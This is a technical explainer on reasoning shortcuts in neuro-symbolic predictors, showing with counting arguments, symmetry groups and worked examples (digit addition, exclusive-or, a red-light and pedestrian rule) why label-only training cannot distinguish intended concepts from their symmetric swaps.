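# Why label-free objectives cannot rule out symmetry-preserving reasoning shortcuts

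## How a model can learn the wrong concepts and still get every answer right

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence is a branch of machine learning that combines neural networks with explicit rules, which people write in logic or arithmetic. Much of the work in the field concerns neuro-symbolic predictors, which answer one fixed kind of question about an input in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor turns the raw input into a handful of discrete properties called concepts, such as which digit an image shows or whether a traffic light is red. The second step, reasoning, applies the rules to these concepts to produce an answer.

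The design lets an engineer look up the concepts behind any answer and reuse the extractor for another job that needs the same concepts. Both benefits depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. For example, the output named "red light" has to respond to red lights and nothing else. Training often fails to ensure this. A network can follow the rules and answer every training example correctly while its concepts stand for the wrong things, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

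### Training on answers alone

Write x for the input, c for the list of concepts that the extractor outputs, and y for the answer. The extractor assigns a probability p(c|x) to every possible c. The rules are a function β from concepts to answers; for the addition of two digits, β(c₁, c₂) = c₁ + c₂. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the concept lists that lead to it:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x), summed over every c with β(c) = y.

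DeepProbLog, which attaches probabilistic logic programs to neural networks, works this way. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) builds its analysis of shortcuts on DeepProbLog.

The standard exercise uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images, x, and the sum of their digits, y. The sum is the only label. The individual digits are not labelled, because such annotations are expensive to collect in realistic applications. Training maximises the log-likelihood, the average of log p(y|x) over the examples. Its highest possible value is zero, which the model reaches by giving every correct answer probability one.

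Suppose an image of a 2 and an image of a 3 are labelled only with their sum, 5. A half-trained network gives the first image probability 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 4. DeepProbLog treats the two digits as independent, so the probability of the answer 5 is 0.9 × 0.8 from the pair (2, 3) plus 0.1 × 0.2 from (1, 4), or 0.74. Training from here will probably move towards (2, 3), but the probability of the answer 5 would reach the same maximum if the network settled on (1, 4), (0, 5), (3, 2), (4, 1) or (5, 0).

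Other training examples sometimes rule out the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 overview of the field by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, gives a toy case with two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the sum 5. A network that classifies each image separately can learn the right digits, but it can also learn to output 4 for a 2, 1 for a 3, 3 for a 4 and 6 for a 5, and both sums still come out right. Adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10 and a 3 and a 5 with the sum 8 rules out the second solution, because the pair of 5s forces the network to output 5 for a 5, which fixes the outputs for 4 and 3, and the output for 3 then fixes the one for 2.

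### What counts as a shortcut

Under the 2023 definition, a reasoning shortcut is a concept extractor that reaches the highest log-likelihood available to the model on the training set but whose concepts differ from the true ones. The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. A network that scores below the maximum may also have bad concepts, but longer training or more examples can in principle fix them. A shortcut can remain after training has fully succeeded, so the training score does not reveal it.

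Defining true concepts requires an account of where the data come from. Marconato and colleagues suppose that each input is generated from a list g of true concepts, which nobody observes, and some style, such as a person's handwriting. They also assume that the image determines the concepts and style that produced it, so no image is ambiguous between a 1 and a 7, and that the true concepts determine exactly one answer, through the same rules β that the model uses. Addition meets the second condition. Real handwriting meets the first only approximately, but the idealisation makes learning easier by removing noise and illegible digits, so any remaining confusion must come from how the learning problem is set up.

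Under these assumptions one can forget about pixels. Collect all the images that show a given g and look at what the extractor outputs for them. If it always outputs the same list c, its behaviour on g amounts to a single arrow from g to c, and its behaviour overall amounts to a map α from true concepts to learned ones. The intended grounding is the map that leaves everything where it is, α(g) = g. Any other α fits the training answers perfectly as long as

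β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

A map with this property is label-preserving: it may scramble the concepts, but never in a way that changes an answer.

An extractor can also hedge, for example by putting half its probability on (2, 3) and half on (1, 4). A perfect score requires probability one on the correct answer, so every concept list that receives any probability must itself lead to that answer. A hedged optimum is therefore a weighted average of deterministic maps that are each optimal. Marconato and colleagues prove this for methods based on probabilistic logic, and they also prove the converse, that every weighted average of optima is an optimum. Two label-preserving maps therefore give infinitely many hedged solutions.

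DeepProbLog cannot represent every average, because it treats concepts as independent given the input. It cannot represent the half-and-half split above, for example, since independent digits would also give weight to (2, 4) and (1, 3). Logic Tensor Networks, a method that replaces true and false with degrees of truth, score some averages below the maximum. And if the rules allow several answers for the same concepts, hedged optima can exist that no combination of deterministic optima produces. These exceptions do not remove the deterministic shortcuts, which are the same for all these architectures, because every architecture derives the same answer once the extractor is certain of its concepts. The 2026 overview also reports a theorem under which a task with no deterministic shortcut has no shortcut of any kind. Besides the two assumptions above, the theorem requires that a model become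 less sure of its answer when it spreads its belief over concept lists with different answers, as it does under probabilistic logic.

### Counting the wrong solutions

Deterministic maps have the further advantage that one can count them. Go through every map α that the extractor is able to implement, and score one for each map that preserves all the training answers:

N = Σ over α of 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) ].

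Here 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero if it fails, and supp(G) is the set of concept combinations that occur in training. This is the counting theorem of 2023. The intended map always passes the test, so the number of deterministic shortcuts is N − 1, and a task is free of them when N = 1. (The 2026 overview subtracts the one inside its formula and then remarks that a task has shortcuts when the result exceeds one; it should read zero.)

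If the extractor can implement any map and the training data contain every combination, the number of maps that get every answer right is easy to calculate. If n concept lists lead to the same answer, each can be mapped to any of the n without changing that answer, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the answers. When the task is to add two digits, one pair sums to 0, two pairs sum to 1, and so on up to ten pairs that sum to 9, after which the counts fall again. The product is about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. One of these maps is the intended one. Another outputs (1, 4) for every pair that sums to 5. A milder one outputs the two digits in the wrong order, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) traces to the commutativity of addition.

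Training might not find the bad solutions even when many are possible. To test whether it does, the 2023 paper trained models on all hundred digit pairs, using a network that could classify the two images jointly, until thirty models per method had a likelihood of at least 0.95. The share that had learned a shortcut was 96.7% with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the semantic loss (which uses the rules as a training penalty), and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. These rates are unsurprising given how many of the possible solutions are bad, but they apply to a network whose structure gave no hint that the input was two separate digits.

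### The red light and the ambulance

Papers on the subject often use the example of a self-driving car with two concepts, red light and pedestrian. The car must stop if either is present and may go otherwise, so of the four possible combinations, only the empty road leads to "go" and the other three lead to "stop". A model can map each combination to any combination with the same label, which gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 possible mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, which remain possible even if the training data contain every combination.

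In one of the 26, the extractor merges the concepts and reports a red light and no pedestrian whenever either is present. In another, it swaps them, reporting pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. A car using either extractor drives correctly on the road. Suppose an engineer then installs one of these extractors in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is present.

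| Scene | Car, all three extractors | Ambulance, intended concepts | Ambulance, merged concepts | Ambulance, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | go | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go | go |
| Both | stop | stop | go | stop |

With merged concepts, the ambulance drives at every pedestrian. With swapped concepts, it drives at a pedestrian when there is no red light, and stops at a red light when there is no pedestrian. The new rule is correct and the extractor has not changed, but the answer now depends on telling pedestrians from red lights, which made no difference under the old rule. Explanations can be wrong even before anyone reuses the extractor, since a car that brakes for a pedestrian will give a red light as its reason. As Marconato and colleagues concede in the overview, the shortcut does no harm to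 someone who only wants stop-or-go decisions under the original rule, on the original kind of road.

Real driving footage provides similar but noisier evidence. The BDD-OIA data set consists of dashcam frames with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score out of 100. With concept labels added, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell slightly, to 68.2. An action score of 71 is far from a perfect fit, so the definition of a shortcut applies only loosely, and some of the concept errors are surely ordinary mistakes. Still, the model trained on actions alone had the better action score and much worse concepts, as one would expect if the actions did not fully determine the concepts.

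### Where shortcuts come from

Each part of the counting formula corresponds to something a designer can change. Marconato and colleagues identify four such factors: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

The rules affect N through β. The 2026 overview compares two tasks on the same pair of binary concepts. In the first, the answer is 2c₁ + c₂, which takes a different value for each of the four combinations, so the answer determines the concepts and N = 1. In the second, the answer is "c₁ or c₂", as in the driving rule, and N = 27. Few useful rules are of the first type, since rules are usually meant to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

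α only has to meet conditions for the combinations in supp(G), so each missing combination removes a condition. The task MNIST-EvenOdd supplies only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, half of them purely even and half purely odd. Even a network that classifies each digit separately can learn the wrong concepts from these pairs. For the even digits, the training sums are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network outputs t for a 6, it must output 6 − t for a 0, 10 − t for a 4, 2 + t for an 8 and 8 − t for a 2. Every t from 1 to 6 keeps all five outputs between 0 and 9. The correct value is t = 6, but with t = 1 the network reads every even digit as an odd one. The odd digits also have six solutions, which makes 36 in all. (The paper's appendix counts seven for each half and 49 in all, but the sums it lists allow only six.) Adding the missing pairs would fix this task but not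 the driving rule, which has its 26 shortcuts even with complete coverage.

The objective determines which maps are optimal. A designer can add terms to the log-likelihood, for example one that requires a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts and the style. That term penalises the merged extractor above, which gives a lone pedestrian and a lone red light the same description, but it does not penalise the swapped extractor.

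Finally, the architecture limits which maps the sum runs over. Suppose the same network classifies each digit in an addition problem separately, an arrangement known as weight sharing. Two images of the same digit g must then satisfy α(g) + α(g) = 2g, so α(g) = g, and only the intended map remains of the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. In the experiment on the hundred digit pairs, weight sharing reduced the share of models with shortcuts to zero for all three methods. The remedy requires an input that splits into separate parts of the same kind, as two digits do, whereas a street scene isn't already divided into one image of the traffic light and another of the pedestrian.

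Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that only concept labels prevent shortcuts in general, and most applications lack them. Of the other remedies, changing the objective is the easiest, since an extra term requires no new rules, data or annotators. A well-chosen term can remove some shortcuts, such as the merged extractor. The open question is which shortcuts no objective can remove without concept labels. The first candidate is the swapped extractor, which swaps two concepts but keeps them distinct.

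## When swapping concepts leaves the rules true

The extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians keeps all the information about the scene, so someone who discovered the swap could repair the model by exchanging the names of its two outputs. Renaming cannot repair the merged extractor, because its output is the same for a lone pedestrian and a lone red light. For the swap, the map α from true to learned concepts is one-to-one, so different lists of true concepts always become different lists of learned concepts. For the merged extractor, α sends several lists of true concepts to the same list of learned concepts.

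A symmetry of the rules is a one-to-one map σ on the set of all concept lists that preserves labels, meaning β(σ(g)) = β(g) for every g. Because the number of lists is finite, σ has an inverse σ⁻¹. The inverse also preserves labels, since β(σ⁻¹(g)) = β(σ(σ⁻¹(g))) = β(g), and so does any chain of symmetries. The symmetries therefore form a group. Applying every symmetry in the group to the learned concepts of one grounding produces a set of groundings, called its orbit, that all give the same answers.

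Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, apply the same idea to single inputs, where the concept lists that tie are those that the group can turn into one another. They also write that every output-preserving relabelling has an inverse, but the merged extractor is a counterexample. For any one scene, some symmetry gives the same report as the merged extractor. No single symmetry does so for all scenes, because it would have to report a lone red light both for a lone pedestrian and for a lone red light. A group can therefore identify which concept lists tie for a given input, but it leaves out the extractors that merge concepts.

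### Renaming values and exchanging positions

A value relabelling renames the values but keeps every concept in its position. The same permutation can apply at every position, as when one network reads all the digits and labels every 0 as a 5. Each position can also have its own permutation, as when two networks read the two digits of a sum and each makes its own systematic error. A position exchange moves values between positions without renaming them. For example, the learned red-light concept takes the value of the true pedestrian concept and vice versa, or the extractor reports the digits of a sum in the wrong order.

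Most symmetries follow neither pattern nor any combination of the two. For ordinary addition, a map can swap (2, 3) with (1, 4) and leave the other 98 pairs unchanged. This map is one-to-one and preserves every sum, but it changes a 2 to a 1 only when a 3 follows it.

The maps a model can learn depend on what its networks receive. A network that receives the whole input can learn any of these maps. If a separate network reads each position, the model cannot exchange positions, because the network for the first digit has no information about the second. If one shared network reads every position, any relabelling must be the same at every position. In a street scene, the pedestrian detector and the red-light detector receive the same image, so they can exchange roles.

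The 27 label-preserving maps of the driving rule include examples of almost all of this. A one-to-one map must keep the empty road fixed but can rearrange the other three scenes in 3! = 6 ways. One of the six is the identity, and one exchanges the two concepts. The other four follow no simple pattern. One of them, for example, swaps "pedestrian only" with "both". The six include no value relabelling other than the identity, because flipping either concept would turn the empty road into a scene that requires a stop. The remaining 21 maps merge scenes.

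### Exclusive-or on two bits

Exclusive-or gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal, so the pairs 00 and 11 lead to the answer 0 and the pairs 01 and 10 lead to the answer 1. A label-preserving map can send each of the four pairs to either of the two pairs with the same answer, which makes 2⁴ = 16 maps. In a one-to-one map, 00 and 11 either stay put or trade places, and so do 01 and 10. That leaves four:

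| True bits | Identity | Flip both bits | Exchange positions | Flip and exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 11 | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 | 11 | 00 |

The other twelve maps give some different concept values the same output. Eight of them merge either 00 with 11 or 01 with 10, but not both, and four merge both pairs. An extractor that merges both might output 00 whenever the bits are equal and 01 whenever they differ. It then computes the answer itself and uses the two concepts to encode it.

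The four symmetries divide the sixteen maps into four orbits of four. The orbit of the intended grounding is the four maps in the table. The other three orbits contain only mergers, because applying a one-to-one map to a merger's output cannot separate inputs that the merger has sent to the same value.

Now suppose two networks each read one of the two bits, and write ⊕ for exclusive-or. They have to satisfy α₁(a) ⊕ α₂(b) = a ⊕ b for all bits a and b, which rearranges to α₁(a) ⊕ a = α₂(b) ⊕ b. The left side depends only on a and the right side only on b, so both equal a constant. If the constant is 0, both networks are right, and if it is 1, both flip their bit. This rules out the mergers and the position exchange, but not the flip. Using one network for both bits does not remove the flip either, since the two networks already make the same error. (With three bits the shared flip would fail,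 because flipping all three changes the answer.) So for two-bit exclusive-or, complete data and weight sharing still leave two readings that fit the answers equally well.

### Addition with and without the tens digit

Suppose the label on a pair of digit images is the last digit of their sum (addition modulo ten), so a 7 and an 8 have the label 5. A single shared network that reads each digit a as α(a) gets every label right if α(a) + α(b) and a + b have the same last digit for all a and b.

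Let δ(a) be the error α(a) − a, again modulo ten. The condition becomes δ(a) + δ(b) ≡ 0 for every pair, where ≡ means equal modulo ten. Setting b = a gives 2δ(a) ≡ 0, so δ(a) is 0 or 5. Setting b = 0 gives δ(a) ≡ −δ(0), and because −5 and 5 are the same modulo ten, every digit has the same error as 0. So the network either reads all digits correctly or is off by five on every one. In the second case it swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, so it would read the house number 27 as 72.

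Ordinary addition has no such tie, because 2α(a) = 2a has only the solution α(a) = a. The tie modulo ten also depends on ten being even. With the digits 0 to 8 and addition modulo nine, 2δ(a) ≡ 0 implies δ(a) = 0, so a shared network would have to learn the right digits.

If each position has its own network, the first network can be off by any k as long as the second is off by −k. This gives ten solutions for addition modulo ten. In ordinary addition, k must be 0, because any other shift would push some digit below 0 or above 9. The counts below assume that every combination of concepts occurs in training. Each cell lists the number of label-preserving maps, followed by the number of those that are one-to-one.

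| Rule | One network for the whole input | A separate network per position | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light or pedestrian | 27; 6 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 16; 4 | 2; 2 | 2; 2 |
| Addition modulo ten | 10¹⁰⁰; about 4 × 10⁶⁵ | 10; 10 | 2; 2 |
| Ordinary addition | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸; about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |

In the first column, one-to-one maps are a tiny share of the solutions for both kinds of addition, and nearly all of them are irregular. Modulo ten, for instance, shifts and position exchanges together account for only 20 of the 4 × 10⁶⁵ one-to-one solutions. In the other two columns, every remaining solution is one-to-one, so any tie left there is a pure symmetry.

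### When training covers only part of the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a task called MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. One shared network reads all the digits. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces it to read 0 correctly, and 0 + 1 = 1 then does the same for 1. If it reads a 2 as t, it has to read a 3 as 5 − t and a 4 as 6 − t. Since 6 − t cannot exceed 4, t is 2, 3 or 4, and the network reads the digits 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 in one of three ways:

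- 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is correct;
- 0, 1, 3, 2, 3, where 2 and 4 both become 3;
- 0, 1, 4, 1, 2, where 1 and 3 both become 1.

Only the correct reading is one-to-one, so this task has shortcuts but no symmetry other than the identity. If a designer could make the network use each digit name exactly once, no shortcuts would remain.

A reading can merge two digits without merging any training examples. The reading 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 maps both 2 and 4 to 3, but the training pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 4) become (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3), which are still four different pairs. It does merge pairs that never occur in training, such as (2, 2) and (4, 4), which both become (3, 3). The definition of a symmetry therefore requires a map that is one-to-one on all concept lists, including those that do not occur in training.

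Takemura and colleagues also wrote a program that lists every valid map for a given set of rules. For MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with 16 of the 100 digit pairs, it finds 35 shortcuts, which together with the correct map make up the 36 maps derived earlier. Only one of the 35 is one-to-one, the map a → a + 5 from addition modulo ten. It works because each of the training sums (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9) combines a digit below five with a digit of five or more. The map adds five to the small digit and subtracts five from the large one, so 4 + 8 becomes 9 + 3 and the sum is unchanged. Any pair of small digits would rule it out, since 2 + 3 would become 7 + 8. Missing data can thus create a symmetry that the full rule does not have. For exclusive-or on digit images, the program finds one shortcut whether or not it requires maps to be one-to-one, as expected if the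 shortcut is the flip.

### Testing a set of rules for symmetries

For a small task one can list all the maps, but Takemura and colleagues also looked for structural signs that a set of rules has a single solution. They restrict this part of the analysis to one-to-one maps. Their first example has four digits, 0 to 3, and two rules: the readings of 0 and 3 must sum to 3, and so must the readings of 1 and 2. The network can read 0 in four ways, which fixes its reading of 3, and it can then divide the two remaining names between 1 and 2 in two ways. That makes eight valid maps, of which seven are shortcuts. Labelling the digit 1 leaves two of the eight. (The main text gives four, which is the number when digits may share a name; the appendix of the extended version has the right figure.)

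The paper describes such ties with an automorphism group. A permutation of the digit names belongs to the group if applying it to any valid map gives another valid map. In the example, the group contains the eight permutations that send each of the pairs {0, 3} and {1, 2} to itself or to the other pair, with its digits in either order. Applying these permutations to the intended map produces all eight valid maps.

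An obvious test for shortcuts is to swap two names at a time and check that every swap breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this test is necessary for the intended map to be the only valid one, because each swap produces a different map. They also show that passing it is not sufficient. Suppose there are three outputs and the names 0, 1 and 2, and each output after the first must be one more than the output before it, modulo 3. The intended map is (0, 1, 2). Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the rule, and the other two swaps also fail. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules because they shift all three names together.

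Takemura and colleagues attribute the gap to cycles of three or more names, but addition modulo ten shows that it is somewhat wider. The map a → a + 5 consists of five swaps of two names, and the rules hold only when all five happen together. Exchanging only 0 and 5, for example, turns 0 + 1 = 1 into 5 + 1 = 6. A test that tries one swap at a time therefore misses this symmetry.

Takemura and colleagues point out that the solution may not be unique even if the group contains only the identity. A permutation belongs to the group only if it turns every valid map into a valid map, so the group leaves out permutations that do this for some valid maps but not others. For example, suppose the successor rules also require that the first output is never 2. The valid maps are then (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). Rotating the names turns the first map into the second, but it turns the second into (2, 0, 1),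 which the new condition forbids. The group therefore contains only the identity, even though one of the two maps is a shortcut.

The gap closes when every combination of concepts occurs in training, because every valid one-to-one map is then a member of the symmetry group. When combinations are missing, a valid map may send a pair seen in training to one that was not. In the toy case with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, the wrong network reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, which keeps the sum. Applying the same map again turns the 3 into a 1, so the sum stays 9 only if the map turns 6 into 8, which no training example requires.

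Takemura and colleagues leave open which properties of the rules guarantee a single solution. They considered whether the rules link all the outputs, directly or through other outputs. The successor rules link all their outputs but still have shortcuts. The MNIST-Half rules have only one one-to-one solution, even though none of them connects 0 and 1 with the other digits.

### One permutation for each position

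The automorphism group assumes that all outputs draw on a single list of names, which suits digits but not objects with a colour, a shape and a material. Xu's preprint *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) instead allows a separate permutation of the values at each position. Xu then asks what share of solution pairs are not connected by any symmetry. If the share is zero, every wrong solution is a relabelling of the right one. If it is high, the rules leave ambiguities that relabelling does not describe.

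The main test case is CLE4EVR, a benchmark with images of two objects that must match in colour, shape and material. Xu's version has two colours, three shapes and two materials. The six concepts can take 144 combinations, 12 of which satisfy the rule. With one permutation per position, there are 24 symmetries, each of which relabels the colours, shapes and materials in the same way for both objects. These symmetries connect all 12 solutions, so the share of unconnected pairs is 0%.

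Xu then applied a single permutation to every attribute, as in the original definition. This required padding each attribute to three values and numbering them in the order of the configuration file. Colour and material have only two real values, so a shared permutation can only swap values 0 and 1 and leave value 2 alone. It swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star, but never moves the third shape, the toroid. The 12 solutions therefore form six connected pairs, and the other 60 of the 66 possible pairs, or 90.91%, appear unconnected. When Xu listed the shapes in a different order, a different shape stayed fixed. The 90.91% thus comes from the padding, not from Takemura and colleagues, who report 5,759 one-to-one shortcuts for CLE4EVR under an encoding that they do not describe in full, a count Xu does not dispute.

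A reasonable middle course is to use one permutation per attribute, shared by both objects. This also leaves 0% of the pairs unconnected until the objects' sizes, which the rule does not constrain, are added. A shared permutation cannot make two equal sizes unequal, so the solutions then split into two groups and 44.86% of the pairs become unconnected, while separate permutations still connect everything. Xu relates this choice to the model's design, since a network that reads both objects can only relabel them in the same way, while separate networks can relabel them independently.

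None of these groups includes position exchange, which can make a large difference, as another benchmark, Kandinsky, shows. Its rule requires two of three objects to match in both colour and shape, and the third to have a different shape. Relabelling colours and shapes leaves 81.99% of the pairs of solutions unconnected, because it cannot turn a scene in which objects 1 and 2 match into one in which objects 1 and 3 match. Allowing the objects to exchange positions as well lowers the share to 44.72%. In the remaining pairs, the odd object has the same colour as the other two in one solution and a different colour in the other. The rule allows both cases, but no exchange or relabelling turns one into the other.

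Xu uses "symmetry" more broadly than the one-to-one maps of concepts defined above, and the two notions differ on MNIST-Half. Xu permutes the network's reading of each digit separately, so the reading of 2 can undergo one permutation and the reading of 4 another. These permutations connect all three solutions of MNIST-Half, including the two that merge digits. A renaming applied to the network's outputs could not connect them, because it would have to treat an output of 3 the same way whichever digit the image showed. A share of 0% in Xu's tables therefore does not imply that every shortcut is one-to-one.

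### When relabelling explains every alternative

Xu's measurements often concern one answer at a time. For the sum 5, exchanging 1 and 2 in the first position and 3 and 4 in the second turns (1, 4) into (2, 3) and keeps the sum. Similar relabellings connect all the pairs for each of the 17 sums with more than one pair. But the relabelling that works for 5 fails for 6, where it turns (1, 5) into (2, 5). A symmetry of the whole rule must work for all answers at once, and Xu notes that for ordinary addition only the identity does. One answer can also have solutions that no relabelling connects. When two digits multiply to 0, relabelling cannot turn (0, 0), where both factors are zero, into (0, 7), where only one is. It also cannot turn (0, 7) into (7, 0), although exchanging the positions can.

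For digits and other concepts with several values, Xu gives conditions that guarantee that relabelling connects all solutions and others that guarantee that it does not, but no complete test. For yes-or-no concepts there is an exact answer. A bit can only be kept or flipped, so relabelling a list of bits means combining it with a fixed list by exclusive-or in each position. For example, combining three bits with 101 flips the first and third. The symmetries for one answer then correspond to a subspace, which is a set of lists where combining any two members by exclusive-or gives another member. Combining every member with one fixed list gives an affine coset.

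Xu proves that relabelling connects all the solutions for an answer exactly when those solutions form an affine coset. If relabelling connects them, then combining any one solution with the symmetries gives all the solutions. The symmetries form a subspace, so the solutions are a coset. Conversely, if the solutions are a coset, combining them all with any member of the underlying subspace only rearranges them. Every member is therefore a symmetry, and these symmetries connect all the solutions.

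For exclusive-or on two bits, the solutions for the answer 0 are 00 and 11. They form a subspace, since 00 ⊕ 11 = 11 and 11 ⊕ 11 = 00. Combining each with 01 gives 01 and 10, the solutions for the answer 1. Both sets are affine cosets, and flipping both bits maps each set to itself. Every alternative reading of a pair is therefore a relabelling of the true one. The same holds for exclusive-or over any number of bits.

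The driving rule fails the test because it has three solutions for "stop" (01, 10 and 11), and the size of a coset is always a power of two. The identity is the only relabelling that preserves this set, so no such relabelling maps one of the three scenes to another. Swapping red light and pedestrian exchanges positions, which this theorem does not cover.

Every flip except the empty one changes every list, so the solutions for an answer split into orbits, each as large as the number of symmetries. With n solutions and s symmetries, the share of unconnected pairs is 1 − (s − 1)/(n − 1). The rules of BDD-OIA, the dashcam data set, depend on 20 yes-or-no concepts, since the 21st, a clear road, follows from four of the others. According to Xu, 812,250 combinations of the 20 lead to the answer "stop, and do not turn", and there are just two symmetries. One is the identity, and the other flips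 the concept "follow", which appears in the rule for moving forward but never affects the outcome, because the road is clear whenever nothing requires a stop. The share of unconnected pairs is therefore 99.9999%. A scene with only a pedestrian and a scene with only a red light are one such pair, since their concept lists differ in two places and flipping "follow" changes only one.

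## The general argument: an objective that respects the swap cannot choose

The ties described so far concern only the answers. Training objectives often contain other terms, such as a reward for rebuilding the image, and a designer may hope that one of them favours the intended concepts. Nobody can test every possible term, but a short argument shows that a whole class of them cannot help, even in combination.

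Take a concept extractor p(c|x) and a one-to-one map σ on concept lists. Applying σ to the extractor gives the swapped model

p_σ(c|x) = p(σ⁻¹(c)|x).

The inverse appears because the swapped model reports c whenever the original reports the list that σ turns into c. If the original always outputs the true concepts g, the swapped model always outputs σ(g). The argument has three premises:

1. σ is a symmetry of the rules, so β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every concept list c.
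2. The model class, meaning everything the chosen architecture can represent, is closed under σ. If it contains p, it also contains p_σ.
3. The objective is invariant: each of its terms has the same value for p_σ as for p.

The conclusion is that if p has the best score in the class, so does p_σ.

Let L be the objective, with higher values being better, and let p* be a model that maximises L over the class. The class is closed under σ, so it contains p*_σ. L is invariant under σ, so L(p*_σ) = L(p*), and p*_σ is also a maximiser. The same argument applies to every symmetry that satisfies the premises, so every model in the orbit of p* under these symmetries is a maximiser. In particular, if the intended grounding is optimal, so is each of its permutations under these symmetries.

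The proof never mentions the rules. They matter because they make the log-likelihood invariant. The swapped model gives the answer y the probability

p_σ(y|x) = Σ p(σ⁻¹(c)|x), summed over every c with β(c) = y.

If we write c = σ(c′), the sum runs over every c′ with β(σ(c′)) = y. Because σ is a symmetry, these are exactly the lists with β(c′) = y. Each contributes p(c′|x), so the total is p(y|x). The two models therefore give every answer the same probability, on every input and at every stage of training.

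Any other term in the objective needs its own invariance check. If every term is invariant, so is their weighted sum, whatever the weights. If a term uses a second network, such as a decoder that reconstructs the image, "the model" means both networks, and the symmetry has to act on both. If a term is invariant under only some of the symmetries, the argument still applies to those that leave every term unchanged.

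### Exclusive-or as a check

Suppose one network reads two images, a 0 followed by a 1, and the label is their exclusive-or, 1. Halfway through training, the network assigns a probability of 0.2 that the first bit is 1 and 0.7 that the second bit is 1, and it treats the two bits as independent. The table shows what each of the four symmetries does to this model.

| Symmetry applied | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Probability of answer 1 |
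|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Flip both bits | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Exchange positions | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Flip and exchange | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The symmetries move probability between 00 and 11 or between 01 and 10, but never from one answer to the other. The two bits are also independent in each row, so the network can represent all four distributions. If training puts all of the first model's probability on 01, the same training puts all of the others' on 10, 10 and 01, respectively. The last model then happens to be right about this input, but it outputs 11 when the images show 00.

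### When only the best scores tie

The premises are stronger than needed to show that the intended grounding is not the unique optimum. The class only needs to contain one swapped copy of the intended grounding with the same score.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, which uses 16 of the 100 digit pairs, the map a → a + 5 (mod 10) preserves all the training sums, although it is not a symmetry of ordinary addition. A half-trained network that reads a 2 and an 8 as two 5s gets the sum right, while its swapped copy reads two 0s and gets it wrong. The two models therefore score differently during training, but the intended grounding and its swapped copy both score perfectly. Something similar happens with the irregular map that exchanges only the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 4). A model that treats the digits as independent cannot represent the swapped version of every uncertain belief, but it can represent both groundings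 once it is certain.

### More data and better scores

The swapped model matches the original on every input, so each training example adds the same amount to both scores. No number of examples can separate the two models, even if every combination of concepts occurs.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on the exclusive-or of three bits. They trained on all eight combinations and gave the network the true bits instead of images, so perception was not an obstacle. With the same three methods and likelihood threshold as for the hundred digit pairs, all ninety models learned a shortcut. For an unrestricted network, 4⁸ = 65,536 maps fit all the answers, and 576 of them are one-to-one. When they restricted each output to depend on its own bit, the share of shortcuts fell to zero, as one would expect if all three bits shared a single network. On two bits, the same design would still allow the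 shortcut that flips both bits.

A lower loss therefore rules out concepts that lead to wrong answers, but it is no evidence for the intended concepts over their permutations. The answers are equally probable under both, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the relative odds. This also holds for answers on held-out data, so early stopping or tuning based on those answers can't favor the intended concepts either. Researchers who study hidden variables call such quantities unidentifiable, and Marconato and colleagues draw this parallel in their overview of the field.

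If training were equally likely to pick any of n tied groundings, it would pick the intended one in 1/n of runs on average. For addition modulo ten, that would be half of runs with a shared network and a tenth with a separate network for each position.

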